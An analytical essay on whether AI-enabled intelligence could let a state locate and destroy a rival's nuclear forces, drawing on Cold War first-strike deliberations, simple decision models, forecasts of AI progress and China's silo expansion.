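In a calm year the president might put the chance of a Chinese attack at 0.1 per cent. He should then strike only if he himself is more than 99.5 per cent sure of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons, whatever confidence level the system gives. If the system gives 100 per cent but he thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it is wrong, striking would cause 250,000 deaths on average, compared with 100,000 from waiting. Peacetime trials could hardly reduce his doubt to 0.5 per cent, because they can't test the system against whatever China is holding back for a war.

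A president might not order a first strike even knowing the location of every enemy nuclear weapon. If the president thought the costs a strike was certain to bring were as bad as 100,000 American deaths, a strike that could not fail would be no better than waiting.

A leader who would not strike in peacetime would have reason to do so in a crisis. If American and Chinese forces are already fighting over Taiwan and the president sees a 30 per cent chance of a nuclear attack, waiting would result in 30 million deaths on average. Striking first would result in about 10 million, even if the strike was certain to miss a few weapons. Limiting the damage would be reason enough to attack, even if a splendid first strike were impossible.

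The rule treats D2 as fixed, although it depends on how badly the strike fails. If one software error hid every launcher, China could retaliate with its whole arsenal. A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 million people amounts to a million expected deaths, ten times as many as from waiting in the calm case. Leaders may also give more weight to the danger they can picture. Winter-Levy points out that states know what nuclear war looks like, but that it is much less clear how bad life would be after a rival won the race to AGI.

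Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, devised a similar test. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calculated the "critical risk", the chance of being attacked at which striking and waiting are equally good. In the terms used here it is

critical risk = (q × D2 + C) / D1

With the numbers above, the critical risk is about 1 per cent for a strike that is 90 per cent likely to succeed, and about 10 per cent for one that is certain to leave a few weapons intact. Ellsberg used "wait" to mean the best alternative to striking, which need not be doing nothing. A president who can negotiate or put forces on alert may be able to lower the chance of an attack without starting a war.

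### When each side fears the other

The chance that an enemy will attack depends partly on whether it expects to be attacked. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem at RAND in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). He imagines a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

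In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. Each side also has a known probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through error or madness. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − *P*) − *hP*, and attacking is worth *h*(1 − *P*), so waiting is better only while

P < 1 − h

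If *h* is 0.5, a side should strike first only if it believes the probability of an irrational attack is above 50 per cent. If better intelligence made surprise attacks so effective that *h* rose to 0.95, that threshold would fall to 5 per cent.

Schelling found that fear does not feed on itself between two calculating players who know each other's *P*, though he had expected it to. Neither side chooses to attack if both probabilities are below the threshold, and both attack at once if either is above it. Fear does build up gradually if nervousness makes people more likely to shoot, if a divided government decides by vote, or if warning systems make mistakes, all of which can happen in real governments.

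The danger exists even if only one side has the new capability. Ellsberg considered an American proposal to put poorly protected missiles in Europe. The missiles would have made an American first strike more effective and left the Soviet Union worse off if it waited to be hit, so Moscow would have needed less evidence of a coming attack to strike first. An AI system that found Chinese launchers could have the same effect on China if China learned about it. The system's owner would then face a higher risk of attack, which would give it more reason to use the system.

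### The American monopoly, 1945–49

For four years the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without risking nuclear retaliation. Winter-Levy says that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

That is good evidence that C can be high enough to prevent an attack, but victory would not have been easy for the United States. It had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe. The case for attacking also rested entirely on weapons the Soviets did not yet have.

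### Berlin, 1961

By 1961 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons but few that could reach the United States. The American Prospect's *Did the U.S. Military Plan a Nuclear First Strike for 1963* (1994) describes a briefing to President Kennedy that July on plans for a pre-emptive attack. Some senior Air Force and CIA officials apparently believed that American missile superiority might allow a successful first strike in late 1963.

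The Joint Chiefs estimated that a full-force attack under the existing war plan would kill 108 million Soviets, about half the population, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working in the White House, proposed a much smaller attack in case a confrontation over Berlin turned into war. His *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) sketched a surprise attack on 88 aim points at bomber bases and missile sites, compared with 1,077 aim points in the full plan. He thought it might kill between 500,000 and a million Soviet citizens.

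Kaysen saw that the idea required "up-to-date, complete information" about the targets, which the United States did not have. He assumed there were at most eight long-range missile sites, but American forces could then target only four. Bombers might have moved, and missile submarines might be at sea. Some Soviet forces could escape no matter how well the Air Force carried out the raid, and a few megatons on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million people. He still saw a fair chance of substantial success.

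*Consequences of Thermonuclear War Under Various Conditions of Outbreak* (1961), a draft memorandum for the president dated 28 October, estimated the deaths in more detail. Its author is uncertain, and the text available online is a private transcription. The last column of the table gives Ellsberg's critical risk, calculated from the draft's figures for American deaths and assuming that a Soviet first strike would kill 100 million.

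| Who strikes first | American deaths | West European deaths | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet forces not on alert | up to 9 million | 35 million | 9% |
| United States, Soviet forces on alert | 47 million | 64 million | 47% |
| Soviet Union | 90–115 million | not given | – |

If the president had thought the two American cases equally likely, he would have expected a first strike to leave 28 million Americans dead, and should have ordered one only if he put the chance of a Soviet attack above 28 per cent. The memorandum concluded that an American first strike was "clearly preferred" to a Soviet one. Its figures support that conclusion, but the comparison does not settle whether to strike, because it leaves out the possibility that neither side would.

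*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) recounts a meeting on 20 September at which General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, set the same condition. He recommended that, if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet weapons. Kennedy did not comment on this but asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles. The answer was five to ten minutes for missiles that were fuelled and ready, and up to three hours for the rest.

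Kennedy had taken the idea seriously enough to send Power questions about a limited first strike the day before. Taylor passed them on in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. But the Joint Chiefs did not take up Kaysen's proposal, and Khrushchev dropped his deadline over Berlin on 17 October. The episode shows that a cautious president will consider a disarming strike. Because Kennedy never had to choose, it does not show what he would have done if war had seemed certain.

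### Cuba, 1962

A year later Kennedy had to decide whether to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 21 October 1962 General Walter Sweeney presented a plan to do so with conventional weapons. According to the official record, Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Sweeney was certain that the attack would be "successful" but doubted that it would destroy all the known missiles. General Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said it would destroy 90 per cent of them at best.

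American officials had located about 30 of the roughly 48 missiles they assumed were in Cuba, so destroying 90 per cent of the known missiles would have left about 21. Two days earlier, according to *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19*, the Pentagon official Paul Nitze had asked whether they had found everything, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, had said no. Washington also did not know that Soviet troops there had dozens of shorter-range nuclear warheads.

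The records disagree about what the 90 per cent meant. McCone (1962), in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, wrote that the advisers could give no "absolute assurance" of destroying all the missiles and "indicated a 90 per cent probability". A reader could easily take that as a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. If each of 30 known missiles instead had an independent 90 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of destroying all 30 was 4 per cent. A president could misunderstand an AI system's confidence score in the same way.

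Kennedy's advisers had reasons for restraint besides doubt about the missiles. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, objected that the strike would be "a Pearl Harbor type of attack" and could lead to general nuclear war. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued for a blockade because it would cause the least trouble with allies and avoid a surprise attack "contrary to our tradition", as recorded in JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). Taylor later complained to his colleagues about a "Pearl Harbor complex" in the White House, according to Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*.

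Sweeney favoured the strike despite his doubts, and Kennedy told the military to be ready to carry it out from the next morning. Kennedy chose the blockade first, though he knew that more missiles would become operational in the meantime. Imperfect intelligence therefore made the strike less attractive but did not rule it out, and Kennedy might have ordered it if he had had no other way to pressure Moscow.

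### Acting on doubtful intelligence

Leaders have acted on much weaker evidence when a mistake would do less harm. In May 2011 President Obama sent commandos to a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Obama later called it a "55/45 situation". If the intelligence had been wrong, he might have lost a small team of soldiers and started a serious quarrel with Pakistan, but he would not have put an American city at risk.

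The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a less straightforward case. American intelligence agencies had stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The error contributed to a war that killed about 4,500 American troops and far more Iraqis. President Bush did not think he was acting on odds of 55 to 45, because much of the doubt had disappeared from the intelligence by the time it reached the public and his speeches. Nobody insisted on near-certainty, partly because the risk to the United States was limited and partly because most people were too confident in the intelligence to think they needed to.

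The limited consequences of error explain the bin Laden raid well and Iraq in part, but they cannot be the whole explanation. Kennedy's blockade also risked nuclear war, and his aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president later put the odds at between one in three and even. Kennedy accepted that risk because every option seemed dangerous, including leaving the missiles in Cuba. Leaders may therefore demand near-certainty before starting a nuclear war when they feel safe, yet accept terrible odds once they believe they are already in danger. The peaceful outcome of 1962 does not show that the risk was small, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette, in Schelling's example, is no reason to think the game is safe.

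### What a successful strike would still cost

A strike that destroyed every weapon would still kill people and could harm the attacker. Pimpale counts the nuclear taboo, a deep reluctance to use nuclear weapons, among the obstacles to a disarming strike. Pimpale also notes that Cold War planners expected fallout alone to kill tens of millions of people in the target country. Wind could carry some of the fallout into neighbouring states. If cities or forests burned, smoke could rise high enough to dim sunlight and damage harvests around the world, including in the attacker's own country. Climate scientists disagree about how much smoke would get that high, and an attack on remote silos would probably produce less smoke than an attack on cities.

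The objections to bombing Cuba are only indirect evidence about the nuclear taboo, because Robert Kennedy was objecting to a surprise attack with conventional bombs. A nuclear surprise attack would presumably have met stronger resistance. But the same government had a plan to kill 108 million people if war came, so its moral objections evidently depended on the circumstances.

Allies have reason to object because they may suffer the retaliation. In the more favourable case of the 1961 memorandum, about four West Europeans would have died for every American. China's DF-26 missiles cannot reach most of the United States but can reach Japan and South Korea, so a strike that protected only American cities could still be a disaster for American allies. An ally that feared this might refuse to let the United States use its bases or might warn the intended victim.

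### The argument that a strike could kill few people

Better accuracy could make a strike less deadly. Warheads that missed by hundreds of metres needed yields of hundreds of kilotons to destroy a silo, and explosions of that size near the ground produce a lot of fallout. Building on Lieber and Press's work on accuracy, Pimpale argues that weapons of very low yield could now destroy silos with little or no fallout. He estimates that a strike would kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, a toll he considers well within the range of wars that states are willing to start.

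Low-yield weapons would lower C in the decision rule. If a president cared about every foreign death as much as an American one, a strike that killed two million people abroad could never be justified in the calm case, where waiting would lead to 100,000 deaths on average. A strike that killed 50,000 could be justified if the chance of failure was below 0.5 per cent. Low-yield weapons would therefore weaken the moral barrier, but the attacker would still need the same near-perfect knowledge.

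Low-yield warheads would also be much less useful against mobile launchers. By the same cube-root rule that applies to silos, a 0.3-kiloton warhead has about a tenth of the destructive radius of a 300-kiloton one and covers a hundredth of the area. If it takes three dozen large warheads to cover everywhere a warned launcher could have gone, it would take about 3,600 small ones, nearly the entire American stockpile. The low death toll therefore depends on knowing almost exactly where each launcher is when the warhead arrives.

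A low death toll would not necessarily restrain the victim either. Kaysen hoped that sparing Soviet cities, and keeping a large force in reserve to threaten them, would persuade Moscow not to use its surviving weapons against American cities. He admitted that it was "a matter of speculation" whether these incentives would be strong enough or work in time. A government that had just lost most of its nuclear force might not believe that the attack was over, and might retaliate before it knew how many people had died.

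### Reckless, cornered or badly advised leaders

The decision rule describes a leader who weighs national losses calmly. A leader facing defeat, overthrow or trial may have little to lose personally, and may prefer a small chance of rescue to a safe outcome for the country. A leader who cares little about foreign lives or alliances will set C close to zero. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no other official has the legal power to veto the order. A large attack requires many people to cooperate, and some might refuse, but the system relies on them to obey.

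Bad advice can mislead even a careful leader. Kaysen criticised military planners who defined winning as losing relatively less than the enemy. By that standard, the United States would have won a war in which it lost 30 per cent of its people and the Communist bloc lost 60 per cent. He also worried about false alarms. If the United States launched its bombers and then recalled them, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they were ready again. He feared that officials would be tempted not to accept that an alarm was false, because an attack could come during those hours.

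People also misjudge how reliable machines are. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a common pattern in which users trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn how reliable it is. It cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid had not pointed out, and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Research by the article's author and Lauren Kahn found that this overconfidence is more likely among people who know only a little about AI, which probably describes most heads of government.

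Trusting the system too little would be safer than trusting it too much, because a president who wrongly doubts it will wait. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov distrusted a warning system that reported incoming American missiles, and correctly told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. He had to decide within minutes, whereas a president considering a first strike in peacetime could take weeks and ask many people to look for mistakes. In a crisis, when the decision rule sets the lowest threshold for striking, the president might have no more time than Petrov did.

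## Whether a sudden AI lead could outrun countermeasures

Countermeasures protect weapons only if they are in place when an attack comes. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is how quickly, in months or years, AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how quickly the threatened state adapts. If the attacker is faster, there is a window of vulnerability in which it can find weapons that its rival has not yet hidden again. This could happen even without extraordinary AI progress, because bureaucracy or politics may slow the rival down.

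Suppose an attacker needs *b* months to build a new way of finding launchers. The rival notices the project after *n* months and needs another *r* months to counter it. The window then lasts

n + r − b

months, and it never opens if the result is zero or less. The table uses invented figures.

| Attacker's advance | Months to build (b) | Months until the rival notices (n) | Months to counter (r) | Window |
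|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large radar constellation | 36 | 6 | 18 | none |
| The same, built three times as fast with AI | 12 | 6 | 18 | 12 months |
| The same, against a rival that needs only simple decoys | 12 | 6 | 3 | none |
| Software that gets more out of existing data | 2 | 24 | 1 | 23 months |

In the last row the rival could defeat the software in a month, but it spends two years not knowing that it has to.

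A country can be ahead of its adversary's countermeasures for a time and still be unable to carry out a splendid first strike. The United States had such a window against Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet navy was slow to change its technology and habits, but Winter-Levy says American tracking was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. An attacker would also need part of the window, at least two months on the earlier figures, to check that its new method works.

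*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has survived so far partly because progress was slow. Long-range missiles became accurate, powerful and numerous in stages, and each stage left rivals time to respond. The essay considers what would have happened if the United States had acquired a complete modern missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify its forces, and Moscow would have been strongly tempted to strike first. AI that compressed decades of military research into a few years could recreate that situation.

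### Pimpale's cost argument

Pimpale describes how an AI lead might become a military one. He expects AI to do most of the intellectual work in aerospace, the industry that makes missiles, satellites and interceptors, and so to cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. Only the leading country would get the full savings. The cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of defeating it, would then shift against the country trying to keep its deterrent. In his longer essay, Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to exploit it.

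Pimpale assumes AI agents that do almost all routine office work and most programming, work around the clock, and share what they know with one another. His scenario relies on neither superintelligence nor better robots, though better robots would lower costs further.

He supports the claim about intellectual work with a 2021 index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues, which ranks industries by their exposure to AI. Aerospace manufacturing is in the 70th percentile. The index measures how far the abilities that jobs require overlap with those of AI, not how much money AI would save. Real estate ranks about as high, yet few people expect estate agents' use of AI to make buildings ten times cheaper. Pimpale has better evidence in the recent tendency of models to improve in many fields together. He concedes that they are still weak at physical reasoning, but attributes this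 to a shortage of training data that AI companies could pay to fix.

The tenfold saving is harder to defend. Even if AI made research, development and administration free, costs at Rocket Lab and Firefly would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to eliminate 68 to 80 per cent of production costs, which include materials, bought-in components and the wages of welders and technicians. And AI could not make research entirely free, because some of that spending pays for propellant and test facilities.

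Pimpale replies that component prices also include design work, and expects even larger savings on military equipment than on commercial equipment, because military contractors must produce more documentation and hire from the small pool of people with security clearances. A government would have to clear an AI system only once, and could then run as many copies as it liked.

However, savings on design matter most for things a country builds in small numbers, and Pimpale's projects are enormous. Suppose a radar satellite costs $500 million to develop and each one costs $1 million to build. In a batch of 50, each satellite costs $11 million in total, and free development would cut that to $1 million. In a batch of 2,100, each already costs only $1.24 million, so free development would save just 19 per cent. To save much more, AI would have to reduce manufacturing costs, perhaps by finding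 a design that is cheaper to build.

Launch capacity is a serious constraint on missile defence but a minor one on surveillance. Launching 2,100 small radar satellites would take 35 rockets carrying 60 each. Pimpale's missile defence would need about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would take 36 years to launch at the 2023 worldwide rate of about 2,800 satellites a year. A tenfold increase in launches would cut this to three and a half years, within his two-to-five-year estimate, but the rival could watch every launch.

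Lowering an attacker's costs also helps it less against cheap decoys than against expensive missiles. Suppose an attacker spends $10 million to deliver each additional warhead, and its rival spends $100,000 to make a convincing decoy. A decoy that draws a warhead then costs a hundredth as much as delivering that warhead. If AI cuts the attacker's costs tenfold but not the rival's, the decoy is still ten times cheaper. The rival loses this advantage if the attacker's software can recognise the decoys, because rejecting another thousand would cost almost nothing. We therefore can't tell which side the costs favour without knowing whether sensors can distinguish real launchers from decoys.

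### How long the lead would have to last

Pimpale estimated that the United States was then about seven months ahead of China in AI. If China reached each level of AI seven months after the United States, it would have comparable help for the last 17 months of a two-year American project, or the last 53 months of a five-year one. It could use that help to design decoys, quieter submarines or its own sensors. Unless the lead grows, it is therefore far too short for most of what Pimpale describes.

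He thinks it may grow, because AI that helps to develop better AI gives the leader a compounding advantage. He also suspects that rival companies stay close mainly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, which governments could restrict. But theft could narrow the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect in their AI Futures Project forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

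*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* draws different conclusions about different rivals. The United States probably could not undermine China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could make the outcome of a strike unacceptably uncertain. That uncertainty would give China time to build more survivable forces, which would give it still more time. Russia has a larger and more varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its position will weaken over time. Small nuclear powers are the most vulnerable, because they have fewer weapons and fewer ways to deliver them.

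Those verdicts are plausible about the direction of the risk, but the Russian case is mostly about economic decline and political collapse rather than a disarming strike. The essay considers it unlikely that even a country with a large technological lead would destroy a rival's arsenal by locating it, because the attacker could not be certain enough of success to take the risk. It treats an incomplete strike, combined with missile defences that intercept the surviving missiles, as the more worrying scenario.

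### Advances a rival can see and advances it cannot

Winter-Levy distinguishes an industrial build-up from an improvement in analysis. Rivals can see a state filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, which gives them time to respond. But they may see no sign of better software for processing intelligence that the state already collects.

Hardware can also have a hidden purpose. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as an unrelated project, such as space-based data centres, although this would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Radar satellites need no disguise because governments have good reasons to buy them for conventional war. The rival could count them but could not tell how well the software on the ground used their images.

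A state that hopes to coerce its rival has to reveal its capability, which lets the rival work on countermeasures. Pimpale accepts this but expects the country with better AI to answer each one faster. A faster response would work against a decoy with a detectable flaw, but not against a launcher in a deep tunnel.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

A less visible advance became partly public on 2 December 2026, when the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other federal offices said in a joint statement that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They judged that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They did not name the affected systems or explain the discoveries.

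On the same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In its guidance, the agency told them to find and remove several methods not approved for those networks, but did not say anyone had broken or weakened these methods (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He declined to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Britain had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels.

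The secret discovery is separate from work that Anthropic published on 30 November about the mathematics behind some of the newer encryption standards, though many people confused the two (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was broken. Officials have confirmed neither account, and Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weakness.

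None of these officials connected the discovery with nuclear forces, which may use different encryption. But it shows how AI could improve a state's intelligence without any new sensor. Breaking a missile force's encryption could expose its crews' position reports. The NSA warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted information to decrypt later, and years of stored messages could reveal routines and hiding places even if the force changed its encryption today.

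It also shows how slowly large organisations adapt. An American order from June 2026 gives agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, and until 2035 to finish the transition. Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and Whitehouse did not bring it forward. Governments set these dates before the new warning, and the NSA now wants its most sensitive networks to move faster. A missile force is also much smaller than a national government and could stop transmitting overnight, but it would have to suspect a problem first.

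The American government had a strong reason to issue its warning because the United States depends on the same encryption, but a government whose software could find a rival's launchers would have no such reason to warn anyone.

### How fast AI is improving

Pimpale's timetable already looks cautious about software. He expected AI to complete tasks of several days in the early 2030s. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that public models could already complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50 per cent success. Pimpale extrapolated from a stricter standard of 80 per cent success, so the comparison is rough, but software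 is clearly advancing faster than he expected.

Time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. If that pace continued, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow in two years to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Pimpale thinks two years is the shortest period in which a leader could exploit its advantage.

These figures come mostly from software tasks whose answers testers can check. The models did worse at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR (2026) had also cautioned in January that its tasks were self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration.

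Forecasters now expect further advances in AI much sooner than they did. Every forecaster in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks and be able to do all white-collar work. If that happens, the intellectual labour in Pimpale's argument would become cheap at least four years before his scenario begins in 2032.

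Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign government without spies inside the company would have trouble judging how large a lead it faced.

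The forecasts have changed considerably in a short time. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable indicators was about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. By November, the group thought AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The two comparisons use different measures, so they could both be right, but a defence ministry could not have planned confidently around either.

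Neither time horizons nor these forecasts measure the ability to find a submarine. A programming task normally comes with everything needed to solve it, and running the program shows whether it works. A sonar recording, however, may contain no usable trace of the submarine, and nobody can check a guess about its position without going to look. Time horizons are good evidence that AI could soon write better signal-processing software and design better sensors, but how much those would reveal depends on the ocean and on the submarine's crew.

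### What very fast progress would leave in place

Faster progress would not change physical limits. Making a magnetic sensor 1,000 times as sensitive extends its range only tenfold, however quickly the improvement comes. But people's understanding of the limits could change. A very capable AI might discover a trace of submarines that nobody has thought to look for, just as AI has found unexpected results in mathematics, and the known limits on wakes, sound and magnetism would not rule that out. This possibility is the best reason to doubt long-term assurances that submarines will stay hidden, though it is not evidence that such a trace exists.

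Goldstein and Salib discuss a bolder claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI would find nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They are unsure about this, because nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards, can work with 1950s technology, and are not on networks that an attacker could enter directly. They think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate how far it could transform the world, and the second most common is to imagine a godlike AI for which no task is too hard.

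AI would speed up procurement, but only up to a point. Pimpale acknowledges Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as the bottleneck. If a ten-year weapons programme consists of eight years of design and paperwork and two years of construction and trials, making the design and paperwork instant still leaves two years. Better robots could shorten those two years, but sea trials would still have to wait for ships to reach the right water and for the seasons to change.

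Winter-Levy expects political and institutional limits to outlast many technical ones. Armed forces would have to test the new systems, rewrite their doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps without provoking the rival to strike first. How long that takes varies greatly between states and leaders, and a frightened government might skip much of it. Institutions also slow the defender. An enemy's delay in approving a new sensor does little to help a navy that itself takes years to approve a new decoy, particularly if the enemy's advance is only software.

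Low-tech countermeasures hold up well because they do not require the defender to match the attacker's AI. The most durable ones deny the attacker information. A mountain blocks radar however good the attacker's software is, and a cable that emits no radio signal gives a distant receiver nothing to decrypt. Measures that rely on imitation are less secure, since better software may detect that a decoy is too light or that a disguised launcher turns too slowly. Driving faster also helps less if satellites can track the vehicle continuously. If Geist is right that some of these problems are too hard for any computer, the defender has a further margin, but tunnels would work even if that is wrong.

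All of these measures can still fail if a state adopts them too late. A state that waits for proof of a breakthrough before sending its launchers into tunnels may never get it. If crews already use tunnels and vary their routines every week, the state has less need to know when the attacker's software improved.

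## How states respond when they fear their weapons can be found

A government that merely doubts its second-strike capability may change its forces as much as one that has lost it. Suppose it wants an average of ten missiles to survive an attack. If each launcher has a chance *s* of surviving, it needs 10/*s* launchers. Planners who expect half to survive will be satisfied with 20 launchers, but if they begin to fear that only 5 per cent would survive, they will conclude they need 200, whether or not the rival's software works.

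Building more launchers helps only if some of them would escape. Planners who fear that one program can find every launcher of a certain type have reason to fear that it could find the next hundred too. The state then needs a different kind of weapon, or a way to fire before the attack lands.

### RAND's 2018 study

Edward Geist, who later wrote about deception, made an early version of this argument with Andrew Lohn in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). The paper drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. In the first, 16 people, many of them RAND researchers, worked through scenarios such as the collapse of New START. The second had 19 participants, including prominent AI researchers and nuclear weapons experts. In the third, 15 people, some from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, were asked how they would respond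 to the problems raised in the first two.

The participants disagreed about whether AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a specialist in programs that learn to produce convincing fakes, replied that most machine learning is inherently open to manipulation, so states could use such manipulation to keep their launchers hidden.

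Geist and Lohn's main conclusion, which holds whichever group was right, is that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. Participants thought the riskiest time would be just after AI made something new possible, when mistakes and misunderstandings are most likely.

The study relied on workshops, which collect opinions, so it could not show how likely any of this was. It looked ahead to 2040, but if the forecasts of 2026 are right, much of what it imagined would happen at least a decade sooner. Later writers have mostly extended the argument. Pimpale expects fear of a rival's AI projects to change policy before those projects are complete. Bracken expects every improvement in tracking to provoke a countermeasure, so no advantage lasts long, but still thinks the next 15 years will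 be more dangerous.

### China's silos and early warning

When states doubt that their weapons can stay hidden, their most visible response is to build more. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) projected that China's stockpile, which had roughly tripled since 2020, would exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. North Korea might react the same way. Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, a news report on the RAND study, suggests that the country would want more launchers if American analysts became better at predicting where its launchers were.

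Silos are the easiest launchers to find, but a state facing better surveillance can still use them to absorb an attacker's warheads. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of China's 320 new silos and only 100 held missiles, 440 warheads would hit empty silos. Outsiders have trouble telling which ones are full. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team has not yet confirmed through satellite images the Pentagon's estimate that more than 100 are loaded.

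A rival may see a larger force as preparation for a first strike and build more weapons itself. If Pimpale's cost argument is right, the build-up also gives only temporary protection.

Silos are also well suited to launch on warning, and the Pentagon thinks China's loaded silos are very likely meant for it. China launched two more early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. In December 2024 it fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to in a real emergency. China can probably check the satellites' alerts with large ground-based radars. Korda compares this to the American and Russian practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor.

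If the satellites and the radars each independently gave a convincing false alarm on one day in 1,000, both would do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But a cyberattack or a badly designed computer system could affect both at once. Officials who already expect an attack also may not wait for the second sensor.

Even if launch on warning creates only a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a launch by mistake, the risk over 30 years is about 3 per cent. In the earlier illustration, the chance of a deliberate Chinese attack in a calm year was also 0.1 per cent, so launch on warning would double the risk of a Chinese launch in such a year.

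### What is driving China's build-up?

China's silos are weak evidence that it was reacting to AI. Researchers revealed the three silo fields in 2021, before the recent surge in AI, and China must have planned them earlier. Fear of American surveillance, missile accuracy and missile defence could explain them even without advances in AI.

China may also have reasons to expand its arsenal beyond ensuring that it survives. The U.S. Department of Defense thinks Beijing increasingly hopes its nuclear weapons will limit foreign military involvement in a conventional war, which would be a reason to expand even if nobody could find its launchers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, describes China's strategy as "assured retaliation" and considers it possible that China simply wants to be able to survive a first strike and respond proportionately,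 though the same silos would serve either purpose.

Chinese officials have done little to settle the question. When reporters asked about the loaded silos, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of looking for a pretext to upgrade its own arsenal, according to The Edge Singapore.

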